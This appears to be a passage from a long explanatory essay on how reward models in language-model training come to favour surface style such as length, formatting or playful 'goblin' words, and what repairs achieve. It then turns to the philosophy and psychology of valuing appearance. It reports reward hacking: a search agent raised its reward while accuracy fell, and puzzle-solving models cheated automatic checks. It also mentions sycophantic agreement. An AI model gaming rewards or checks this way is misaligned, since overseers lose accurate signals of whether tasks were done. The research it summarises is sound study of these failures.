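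But the instructions were only part of the cause. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. A reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

These comparisons can't show whether the word "goblin" itself raised the score, because an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was for playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again, but it reports no such test. Shapira and colleagues' result implies that the habit could spread whether or not the word itself raised the score, because answers with goblins tended to score higher.

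OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. But as creature words became more common under that personality during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred, since reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a rewarded behavior will appear only in the setting where it was rewarded.

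OpenAI also describes a loop that could strengthen the habit. The reward favours a playful style, and some playful outputs mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often during training. Developers then train a model to imitate some of the first model's outputs, which makes goblins more likely still. When OpenAI searched the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, it found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared unusually often, though most uses of frogs were legitimate.

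OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the increase came from this loop and how much from direct transfer. It also doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from human preferences or from a model following written criteria. Because it reports nothing about accuracy, the case shows that a reward spread a stylistic habit, but not that the model gave up correctness for it.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to limit these mentions.

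## What do attempts to remove the preference show?

Trying to remove a preference from a reward model, such as one for length, also tests whether that preference is separate from the model's ability to spot errors. If it is separate, engineers should be able to remove it without reducing accuracy. If it is not, accuracy should fall or another preference should replace it. Researchers have found examples of both cases.

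### Changing the training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models by training them further on new data. They searched the original training set for pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the feature, and the researchers added this version to the data as another rejected answer. They also mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena so that the new data wouldn't differ too much from the old.

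Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The improvement was uneven, though:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

In the new pairs, the feature, such as lists or jargon, always appears in the worse answer. Models trained on these pairs therefore learn that lists are bad, when the aim was for them to learn that lists don't make an answer better. This works for jargon, which people disliked. But the models' preference for lists was already about as strong as people's, so the extra training moved the models away from human preferences.

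This method also requires someone to name each feature in advance. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) instead ask a language model which attributes should decide the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

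To discourage everything else, they attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. If someone asks about mortgages, both answers about autumn leaves are useless, so the bold type in one of them shouldn't earn anything. For a score gap d between tied answers, the training penalty is

penalty = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

The penalty is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

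This training raised the RewardBench accuracy of a Bradley–Terry reward model based on Gemma 2 9B from 79.1% to 85.5%. An earlier augmentation method reached 83.5% overall but did better on the harder chat questions (69.2% against 65.8%). Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether models kept their rankings after changes that preserved the text's meaning, such as paraphrasing or stray punctuation. Adding tied pairs made the models more robust than training on the improved and worsened answers alone.

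A reward model trained on the tied pairs could learn to ignore style only when an answer is irrelevant, and still reward it elsewhere. The robustness tests suggest that the model learns to ignore style more broadly, but they don't measure this for each feature separately. The method also assumes that true quality depends only on the attributes the language model lists. If clear layout isn't on the list, the training treats it as noise, even if readers want it.

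### Removing a direction inside the model

Fein and colleagues left the training data alone and edited the reward model's internal state, the long list of numbers from which its last layer computes the score. To find the part that represents length, they averaged the states for padded correct answers, subtracted the average for ordinary correct answers, and scaled the difference to a length of one. The result is a direction, p. They then removed it from the state h of any new answer:

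h′ = h − α (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how far the state h points along p, and α sets how much of that to remove. Setting α = 1 removes all of it, so if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Two answers whose states differ only along p then get the same score.

On the school maths problems, this narrowed the score gap between padded and ordinary answers, both for the old OpenAssistant model, which favoured padding, and for newer models with the opposite bias. Across the answers in RewardBench 2, the OpenAssistant model's correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The reward models' average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count any loss under five points as acceptable. That threshold is generous, since about five points separate the top five models, but the average loss was only 0.8 points.

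The edit also worked when the reward models chose among 64 answers to the same maths question. The relation between length and score nearly vanished, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. In these models, a preference for or against length seems to be largely separable from the ability to judge correctness.

Before Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction, the models preferred direct answers to hedged ones whether or not they could identify the correct answer. Afterwards, every model preferred the direct form on questions where it ranked the answers correctly and the hedged form on questions where it ranked them wrongly. The models evidently contained some information about their own reliability, which a general preference for directness had hidden.

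Removing too much can destroy that information. In another test, the researchers attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured how strongly the confidence level a model preferred correlated with whether it knew the right answer. For the eight-billion-parameter Qwen version of Skywork-Reward-V2, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing one and a half times as much cut it to 0.01. For the Llama version, full removal lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13.

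The researchers also reduced a preference for options in certain positions of a list, at least in three of the five models. They couldn't fix sycophancy, because making the models agree less with users' wrong suggestions also made them agree less with right ones or had some other drawback. They also class sensitivity to a particular language model's writing style as hard to reduce, because it is mixed up with content and varies from prompt to prompt.

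### Reweighting the training data

Wang and colleagues asked which training pairs produce the preference. They estimated each pair's susceptibility, meaning how much the reward model's loss (its training penalty, here measured on benchmark questions) would change if that pair counted for slightly more in training. To do so, they sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model and checked whether the copies that fitted the pair better also did better on the benchmark:

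susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the benchmark, loss on the pair − average training loss)

The researchers calculated three values for each of 74,508 pairs, one each for RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. A negative value means that giving the pair more weight should help the model on those comparisons. They then solved for weights that should make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, and retrained it. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels.

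| Area | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Maths | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

Accuracy on Normal pairs, where style can't help or hurt, barely changed overall. The new weights reduced the effect of style without making the model better at finding errors. In chat, accuracy on Easy and Hard pairs ended almost equal, so style had nearly stopped affecting the result. Nothing changed in code, where the model was close to guessing when styles matched, so it may have had little besides style to judge by.

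Wang and colleagues traced much of the unintended drop on harmless requests to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. The reweighting had cut these pairs to about a quarter of their normal weight, presumably in part because the longer answer won. When they restored the pairs to full weight and retrained, the drop on Easy pairs in this area shrank from 44 points to 13, and the overall gain on Hard pairs remained. Length had been a fair clue to the better answer in those training pairs, because the short refusal was the wrong response.

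Setting a separate target for each area and difficulty avoided most of this damage. However, it gained less than the simpler version on Hard pairs (10.2 points compared with 14.2) and lost more on RewardBench 2 (4.3 points compared with 1.4).

The weights from one Gemma model worked about as well on a smaller and a larger Gemma, adding 16.0 and 13.6 points on Hard pairs, but added only 2.8 on a Llama model. The pairs that produce the preference therefore seem to depend partly on the underlying language model. Computing the estimates takes about 2,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither is a fully independent test.

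### When suppressing one feature strengthens another

All these repairs target the reward model, but developers care about the policy they train with it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that a repair can succeed on the reward model and still fail on the policy, because the policy shifts to another surface feature.

Suppose a reward model gives two points for a long answer and one for sounding certain, and a policy can write either a long, hedged answer or a short, certain one. It writes the long one because that earns more points. If a developer then removes the reward for length, the long answer earns nothing and the short one still earns one point. The policy switches to the short answer because of the reward for certainty, which hasn't changed.

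The argument holds only if surface features carry some real information about quality, since the reward model would not learn them otherwise. The features must also be correlated with each other, as length and hedging are, because expressing doubt takes words. Preference data doesn't determine a single scoring rule, since many rules can fit the same choices.

A typical repair estimates how strongly the score depends on length across a fixed set of answers, and subtracts that amount:

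repaired score = original score − g × length

On that set, the repaired score no longer depends on length, because the developer chose g to make this so. But the trained policy writes different answers, on which the score may depend on length, and on everything else, to a different degree. Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible results by what happens to the policy:

| Change in true quality | Other surface features stay the same | Another surface feature changes |
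|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| None | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that no score calculated on the fixed set can always distinguish these results, even if it includes the true quality of every answer in the set. The proof keeps the reward model, the repair and the fixed set the same and changes only the policy's starting point. Four starting points lead respectively to success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. RewardBench and RM-Bench accuracy are both scores of this kind.

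This proves that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are. A second theorem shows that developers can tell the results apart by comparing the outputs of policies trained before and after the repair, provided they measure both true quality and the other surface features. That condition is difficult to meet when quality is hard to measure, and the comparison can rule out substitution only among the features developers thought to track.

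Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in practice by training a small Llama chatbot with the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. They subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward and ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels.

| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
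| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so the model probably hadn't lost the knowledge. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes in both. Sycophancy showed no clear change.

The fall in accuracy is much larger than the rise in confidence, and the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. A model pushed to be brief might also leave out reasoning it needed to reach the right answer. The reward model was also an awkward choice. Fein and colleagues had found that it already penalised padding, so developers would have had less reason to add a length penalty to it than to an older model.

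A second set of tests applied published repairs to five reward models. One repair estimates the usual score for answers of each length and subtracts it. Across a pool of answers to many requests, it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same request, however, the four newer models ended up favouring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the repair. This bias would affect a system choosing among answers to one request.

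Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published repairs. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting, including Fein and Lamparth's own direction-removal method, which still helped with four of five reward models. Twelve others improved the trained policy, but their studies didn't track enough other features to rule out substitution. Studies of the remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's quality. Some of these repairs may well have worked, but the evidence is incomplete.

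A length penalty could favour flattery as well as confidence. The researchers collected 14,375 responses from eight chatbots to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the author were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't.

### Paying for format only when the answer is correct

Where a program can check correctness, developers can keep a reward for format and make it conditional. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let f be 1 for a well-formatted answer and 0 for a plain one. A bonus of 0.5 can be added or multiplied:

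| Answer | Added: c + 0.5f | Multiplied: c × (1 + 0.5f) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, formatted | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Right, plain | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, formatted | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 0 |

Both rules rank every right answer above every wrong one. They differ because a policy can always format an answer but can't always get it right. Suppose it is right 50% of the time when it writes plainly and 30% of the time when it formats its answers. Plain answers average 0.5 under either rule. Formatted answers average 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 under the added rule and 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 under the multiplied one, so only the added rule rewards the policy for formatting its answers when that makes them less accurate.

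Multiplying limits this trade but doesn't eliminate it. If focusing on format lowered accuracy only to 40%, formatted answers would earn 0.6 and training would still favor them. With a bonus of this size, training could favor formatting even if the policy lost up to a third of its correct answers.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes an agent that answered questions by searching. Its reward added points for matching the reference answer to points for good conduct, such as drawing on the retrieved text and avoiding repeated searches. Between training steps 500 and 1,000 the reward rose, while the share of exactly right answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then changed the formula to

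reward = F + F × σ(F) × (points for conduct)

F measures overlap with the reference answer and runs from 0 to 1. The factor F × σ(F) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at half overlap and 0.73 for a full match. The model could no longer earn conduct points with wrong answers, and Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped. But if the model almost never gets anything right, it earns almost no conduct points, and training has little reward to learn from. For such a model, Verma recommends training on example answers first or giving partial credit.

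Other experiments mostly had similar results. *H²R* (2026) gives right maths answers extra reward for good intermediate steps. Accuracy was 45.65% when wrong answers earned nothing, 41.30% with a softer rule and 39.13% with no such condition. Those figures match 21, 19 and 18 right answers out of 46, so the test may have had only 46 questions. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) tried the reverse condition, giving no reward to answers in the wrong format, even correct ones. Maths accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 75.3% when format was a separate bonus, though this was a single training run.

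Rewarding style can also help keep answers correct. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies the result of an automatic check by a score for how much an answer resembles human work. Models that used code to solve a number puzzle could easily cheat the check, but their cheating answers looked unlike anything a person would write. Multiplying the two scores discouraged cheating, while adding them still gave cheating answers some reward. On bug fixing, it made little difference whether the scores were multiplied or added.

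All of this requires a test of correctness, which maths, code and trivia questions often have but essays, advice, most explanations and pictures don't. A developer could use an LLM judge to check whether an explanation is correct, but style can sway that judge too. GPT-4o, for example, accepted more wrong programs when they included a comment saying they were correct. With such a judge, a polished wrong answer could receive both the reward for correctness and the bonus for format.

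### Whether removal costs something people want

One objection to all these repairs is that they may remove some of what people want. Repaired reward models often become less accurate on the pairs where people chose the more elaborate answer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's score from length alone, then trained the reward model to make its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. Accuracy rose where people had preferred the shorter answer and fell where they had preferred the longer one. Overall accuracy fell slightly, because people had preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs.

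One argument is that removing a model's preference for length takes away a shortcut, not an ability. A model that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on the pairs where people did the same, without understanding anything. But this doesn't show that length was irrelevant to the people who chose. Some may have preferred the longer answer because it explained more. We would need to know why people chose the longer answers to tell whether the model lost only a shortcut.

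Zhao and colleagues found that scores rose steeply with length among short answers, levelled off among longer ones and sometimes fell for the longest. A fixed penalty per word would therefore correct too little for short answers and too much for long ones.

Shinoda and colleagues compared three fixes for FsfairX, the reward model that preferred the answer with the invented autumn hormone. The first was a fixed length penalty, and the second was the method of subtracting the usual score at each length. The third, their own, finds the neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type or repetition of the user's words, and sets those neurons to their typical values.

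| FsfairX on RM-Bench | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Usual score at each length subtracted | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Style neurons set to typical values | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Judging by the gap between Easy and Hard, subtracting the usual score replaced a bias towards elaborate answers with a bias about half as large towards plain ones. Overall accuracy stayed the same. The neuron method had almost no downside but also changed very little.

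The harm from a length penalty can carry over to the chatbot trained with the reward model. When Shinoda and colleagues used a smaller reward model to label training data for a Llama chatbot, adding the penalty lowered the chatbot's win rate against a reference model from 47.5% to 40.2%, but raised its length-adjusted win rate from 37.5% to 44.5%. GPT-4 Turbo judged both comparisons and may favour long answers, so the fall in the raw win rate could reflect either lost content or the judge's bias.

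On the question about leaves, the neuron method reversed FsfairX's choice. The correct answer, about chlorophyll, now scored −3.0625, and the polished wrong one, about an invented hormone, scored −3.1250. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the preference for the correct answer rose from 49.6% to 51.6%, so the repaired model still barely distinguished the two.

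## How do people value the look of an object beyond its use?

Removing a reward model's preference for presentation may remove something people want, but it's often unclear why people value how an object looks. They may enjoy its look for its own sake, or they may take it as a sign that the object works well or that someone skilled made it. Philosophers have argued about this difference since the eighteenth century, and psychologists and archaeologists have encountered it while studying cash machines and stone tools.

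### Kant on beauty and purpose

Immanuel Kant gave the classic account of liking a look for its own sake in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* explains, Kant thought that pleasure in beauty comes from perceiving a thing, unlike the pleasure of eating and drinking, and that it is "disinterested". Roughly, this means the pleasure doesn't depend on wanting the thing or having a use for it.

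Kant imagines someone being asked whether a palace is beautiful. The person might object that vain rulers wasted their people's labour on it, or say that a comfortable hut would do just as well. Both replies may be sensible, but neither addresses whether the palace is beautiful to look at.

Kant also distinguished two kinds of beauty. We judge free beauty without considering what the thing is supposed to be. According to CCCOnline's *Is Beauty Objective or Is It Only a Matter of Preference?*, we appreciate such a thing just by contemplating it, without relating it to anything external. Flowers are Kant's standard example, since even a botanist who knows what a flower does for the plant can ignore this when admiring it. Adherent beauty depends on our idea of what the thing is for. Kant remarks that we could add many pleasing decorations to a building if it were not meant to be a church.

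On one common reading of this account, purpose only sets limits. A church's purpose rules out some decoration, but being good for worship doesn't itself make the church more beautiful.

### Looking fit for purpose

In their 2008 book *Functional Beauty*, Glenn Parsons and Allen Carlson argue that a thing's fitness for its function can itself be a source of aesthetic value. For example, a greyhound looks built to run, and on their view that look is part of its beauty.

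Parsons and Carlson rely on the idea of a proper function, which *Beautiful Functionality* explains as one that belongs to the thing itself rather than a use it happens to have. A bird's wings have the function of flight because flight helped earlier birds survive and reproduce. They extend this idea to manufactured things. The proper function of a chair is to be sat on, because that is why people keep making chairs, even if someone uses one to hold a door open.

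The eighteenth-century writer Edmund Burke had already objected to such theories. He argued that if fitness made things beautiful, a pig's snout would be beautiful, because it is very good for digging. A peacock, though, is beautiful but flies badly. Parsons and Carlson can accept that the peacock is beautiful, because they treat functional beauty as only one kind of beauty. They can also accept that a snout may work well without looking good.

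That second reply makes appearance more important than performance. In a review of Parsons and Carlson's *Functional Beauty*, Ross notes that the older writers they quote took pleasure in objects looking functional, not in whether they actually worked. A chair can look sturdy and still collapse. Someone who admired it may then stop seeing it as sturdy, or may still enjoy its proportions but refuse to sit on it.

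Wittingslow argues in *Properness and Pluralism in Functional Beauty* that the theory doesn't capture how varied functional beauty is. When a power station becomes an art gallery, for example, people may admire how well its great hall suits large sculptures, although nobody built power stations to display art.

### How Hume's critics correct their taste

Kant thought that when we call something beautiful, we expect others to agree. But people often disagree, and Hume's 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste" discusses whether any of them can be wrong. It sets out the view that "all sentiment is right", because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, whereas a belief about a matter of fact can be false.

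Hume thought this view was partly true but incomplete, because some preferences seem absurd. He relied on good critics, who notice fine details, have practice, have compared many works, are free of prejudice and have good sense. Where such critics agree, Hume took their verdict as the standard of taste.

Practice and comparison change what a critic feels as well as what the critic says. Someone new to a kind of painting gets only a vague impression of it, but with practice begins to notice the merits and faults of each part. Someone who has seen only crude paintings may admire one for its bright colours, then like it less after seeing better work. The critic is still responding to how the painting looks, but with a better idea of what paintings can be.

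Hume illustrates fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from the same barrel. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is empty and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom.

In Hume's story, a key found at the bottom of a wine barrel proves the tasters right, but most works of art offer no such proof. Critics of Hume therefore object that his account may be circular, since we seem to recognise good critics by their liking for good works, and good works by the approval of good critics. The qualities Hume requires of a good critic reduce this problem to the extent that we can check them separately. For example, we can test whether someone detects small differences without first agreeing on which paintings are good.

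The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* warns against relying on this one essay, and Hume gives usefulness a larger role in his earlier writing. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he says a pillar should be narrower at the top than at the base because that shape gives us an idea of security. This is close to Parsons and Carlson's view, since the pillar pleases by looking safe.

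### Do attractive machines seem easier to use?

Experiments on cash machines suggest that people also judge how well an object works by how beautiful it looks. In *Apparent Usability vs. Inherent Usability*, Kurosu and Kashimura (1995) asked 26 people, mostly designers and engineers, to arrange the same buttons and displays on a cash machine's screen. They then showed the 26 layouts to 252 students, who rated each one from 1 to 10 on how beautiful it looked and how easy it seemed to use.

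Ratings of beauty and apparent ease of use had a correlation of 0.589, so beauty accounted for about a third of the variation in how easy the layouts seemed. Kurosu and Kashimura also measured how closely each layout followed seven rules that interface designers recommended, such as keeping the cancel button away from the number keys. Six of the rules were only weakly related to apparent ease of use. The seventh, on the arrangement of the number keys, had a coefficient of 0.730 on a measure of association for categorical data.

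That exception doesn't show that the students recognised good design. In *Aesthetics and Apparent Usability*, Tractinsky (1997) compared the ratings in more detail and found that the Japanese students associated ease of use with number keys in a horizontal row. The designers had advised against that arrangement because it makes the hand move inefficiently. But nobody in the Japanese study used the machines, so either the students or the designers could have been wrong.

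Tractinsky repeated the study in Israel, expecting a weaker link because Israeli culture seemed to value aesthetics less than Japanese culture does. The correlation was instead higher, at 0.921 among 104 engineering students. Part of the increase may come from the wider spread of the Israeli ratings, since a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. The average beauty scores of the layouts ranged from 3.5 to 8.5 in Israel but only from 5.2 to 6.8 in Japan.

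The students had also rated each layout's beauty and ease of use one after the other, so one answer could have influenced the next. Tractinsky had another 81 students rate all the layouts on one quality before rating them on the other, and then had 108 students do this on their own computers in random order. The correlations between beauty and ease of use stayed high.

These students had never used the machines they judged, so they could reasonably have treated a tidy layout as a clue to how easy a machine was to use. Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000), in *What is beautiful is usable*, tested whether looks still mattered after use. They had 132 engineering students rate nine of the layouts. Each student then carried out 11 tasks, such as withdrawing cash, on a simulated machine with a layout they had rated high, medium or low for beauty.

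The researchers made the machine worse for about half of the students by adding pauses that averaged nine seconds per task and making some buttons fail on the first press. These students took 37.5 seconds per task, compared with 23.5 for the others. The attractiveness of the layout made no difference to speed.

Afterwards, students who had used a layout they found beautiful rated the machine as easier to use (p < 0.01). Whether the machine had worked well had no clear effect on the ratings. However, each student used only one version, so those with the slow one may not have known that such a machine could be faster. Using both versions would have given them something like the comparison Hume recommends.

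Tuch, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *Is beautiful really usable?*, found the opposite effect. They built four versions of an online shop, combining high or low beauty with high or low usability, and had 80 people each look for items in one version. Beauty didn't affect how usable people thought the shop was, but people who had used a version with poor usability rated it less beautiful afterwards. Tuch and colleagues suggest that frustration lowered their opinion of the shop's looks.

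The two experiments may have had different results because whichever quality varies more affects ratings of the other. Tractinsky and colleagues chose layouts using each student's own ratings, so the groups' average beauty ratings before use were very far apart, at 8.26, 4.97 and 2.07. Tuch and colleagues describe their difference in usability as strong and their difference in beauty as medium to large. According to *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability*, only a few experiments have varied looks and usability separately, so it's too early to say which direction of effect is more common.

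A halo effect, in which people who like one quality of an object rate its other qualities highly too, could explain either result, but Tractinsky and colleagues found some limits to it. Before using the machines, students who found a layout beautiful also tended to find it easy to use (a correlation of 0.66), but they didn't tend to think it contained more information (−0.26).

### Choosing looks over function

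When people call an attractive machine easy to use, they are judging its function, so this doesn't show that they value beauty for its own sake. Their choices between products may be better evidence. Lee and Koubek found in 2010 that before people had used any of the systems, looks clearly affected which one they preferred, while usability affected it only slightly. After use, both affected their preferences.

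Before people use a system, they can see how it looks but have to guess how well it works, so they might choose an attractive one because they expect it to work better. A preference for the attractive system after use is better evidence that they value looks as well as function. But if attractive systems still seem easier to use after people have tried them, as the cash machines did, some of that preference may come from a mistaken belief that they work better.

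A cleaner test would tell shoppers exactly how well each product works. Suppose two kettles boil water equally fast and one is prettier. Shoppers who pay more for the pretty one want something besides speed. The experimenter could then slow the pretty kettle by a few seconds at a time until shoppers switch to the plain one, which would show how much speed they would give up for looks. None of the cash-machine or online-shop experiments asked people to make this trade.

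Beauty can make an owner less willing to use an object at all. Some people leave a handsome notebook blank because writing in it would spoil it, or keep their best plates in a cabinet and eat from plain ones.

However, the owner may be protecting something other than the look. The plates may have been expensive or belonged to a grandmother, or the owner may not want to ruin weeks of a craftsman's work. Offering free, identical replacements would help separate these motives. Someone worried only about losing the look could then use the plates, while someone attached to the originals would probably still hesitate.

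### Symmetrical handaxes

Archaeologists have a similar puzzle about handaxes, stone tools that at least three early human species made for about 1.4 million years across much of Africa and Eurasia. The maker struck flakes from both faces of a stone to leave a sharp edge, usually giving it an oval or pear-shaped outline. Some handaxes seem more symmetrical than cutting requires.

In *Symmetry is its own reward*, White and Foulds (2018) used software to compare the two sides of 1,405 British handaxes, from 22 groups of finds about 520,000 to 300,000 years old. They found that 52% had high symmetry or better, though they had suspected that such handaxes would be rare. Only about 1.4% had virtually perfect symmetry.

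*Handaxes* (Kohn and Mithen, 1999) proposes an explanation based on sexual selection, the process that gave peacocks their tails. Kohn explains that the idea was meant to account for handaxes with no marks of use, handaxes too big for hands, and far more work on form than an efficient tool needs. Making a fine handaxe takes good stone, planning, health and a steady hand, so someone who watched a person make one could learn something about that person as a possible mate. A finished handaxe would be weaker evidence, since its owner might have stolen it.

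Nowell and Chang (2009), in *The Case Against Sexual Selection as an Explanation of Handaxe Morphology*, argue that nobody can test the most important parts of this explanation. Archaeologists can't observe whether skill at making handaxes was partly inherited, whether it was correlated with the maker's biological fitness, or whether females chose mates by it. They also don't know whether males or females made the tools.

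Nowell and Chang also dispute the evidence that many handaxes went unused. One researcher concluded that people had used 57% of the handaxes at Boxgrove, in southern England, for butchery. The rest show no wear, but small movements in the fine silt around them could have erased it. The large piles of handaxes at a few sites may also have built up over generations, so they needn't be the remains of a display.

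Mithen replied in *Handaxes and Sexual Selection* that the critics had misrepresented the theory, which he said had always accepted that handaxes were useful tools as well as signals. Nowell and Chang answered in *Matchmaking in the Pleistocene* with quotations from the 1999 paper. That paper partly supports both sides. It calls handaxes efficient butchery tools, but also classes them as a "social technology" and says people rarely used them for practical work.

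If symmetry made handaxes work better, a social explanation would be less necessary. Nowell and Chang point to arguments that a symmetrical tool is easier to control and less likely to twist in the hand. Machin, Hosfield and Mithen (2007), in *Why are some handaxes symmetrical?*, tested whether symmetry helps by having a professional butcher and an amateur cut up 30 fallow deer with 60 handaxes. They measured effectiveness by the time taken and the butchers' own scores. Symmetry seen from the front explained at most a small part of the differences in effectiveness.

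The experiment makes it unlikely that butchery alone explains the finest handaxes, but people also used these tools on plants and wood, where balance may matter more. A small advantage could also have mattered to someone who cut up animals all their life.

Symmetry might also be accidental, since someone who keeps removing flakes from both edges will tend to produce a fairly even shape. White and Foulds found that more heavily worked handaxes were usually more symmetrical, though the relationship was often weak. But some makers achieved symmetry with little work, by choosing an even stone or shaping one edge to mirror a natural one, which White and Foulds reasonably take as a sign that the makers wanted symmetry.

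Newer evidence from other regions supports them. *The influence of cognitive evolution on handaxe making skill in the Acheulean* (Muller, Shipton and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3D scans of 1,108 handaxes from 12 sites in eastern Africa and the southern Levant. Makers achieved balance between the two faces more often than any other feature that demanded skill, which suggests it was one of their main goals. Skill improved until about a million years ago and then levelled off. That fits the British finds, which are all younger than that and show no rise in symmetry over time.

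People may have put more effort into some handaxes than others. *The Skills of Handaxe Making* (2025) found that handaxes tended to show less skill at places people revisited, and linked these handaxes to everyday jobs. This is consistent with people finishing a tool more carefully when they had a reason beyond the immediate job, but it doesn't show what that reason was.

Handaxe makers may have favoured symmetry because they enjoyed it. Hodgson argues that human vision is especially sensitive to symmetry because it helps us pick out objects, and that symmetrical, typical shapes feel familiar and pleasant. On this view, the makers exaggerated a kind of shape they already liked, and mate choice played no part. White and Foulds similarly propose that making a symmetrical handaxe was rewarding in itself. When archaeologists questioned more than 300 modern people, most preferred symmetrical handaxes,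 and children were more drawn to them than adults were.

The pleasure explanation is about as hard to test as the one about mates, because no one can measure what a maker felt. But it assumes only that makers responded to symmetry as living people do, which is a smaller assumption. It could be true alongside the others, because people may enjoy making something useful or something that impresses onlookers.

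A handaxe that looks like art doesn't prove that its maker valued looks beyond use. Hawks's *Ancient handaxes made from geodes* discusses one from West Tofts in England that has a fossil shell in the middle of one face, as if the maker had framed it. Emily Flanders and Alastair Key scanned the stone in 2023 and concluded that it was an ordinary tool. The nodule was thin and needed little shaping, so the maker could leave the shell in place without spoiling the edge.

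In 2026, Ran Barkai and Muataz Shalata described a group of handaxes from the Sakhnin Valley in Israel, several of which have fossils or crystal-lined hollows on their faces. Hawks thinks a local cluster like this might help show that the makers kept these features on purpose. Archaeologists would first need to know how often such features occur in the valley's stone, and whether the makers kept them more often than chance would predict.

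### Valued for itself or as a sign

Philosophers say that something has final value when people value it for its own sake. A look doesn't have final value for people who care about it only as a sign of something else. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by testing whether people still value the look when it no longer indicates that other thing. Someone who chose a cash machine because its neat layout made them expect it to be fast should lose interest on learning that it is slow, but someone who likes the layout for itself may still enjoy looking at it.

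Final value differs slightly from Kant's disinterested pleasure. A collector who longs to own a vase only for its look values that look for its own sake, but the longing is an interest in Kant's sense. The collector's pleasure in seeing the vase can still be disinterested if it doesn't depend on owning the vase.

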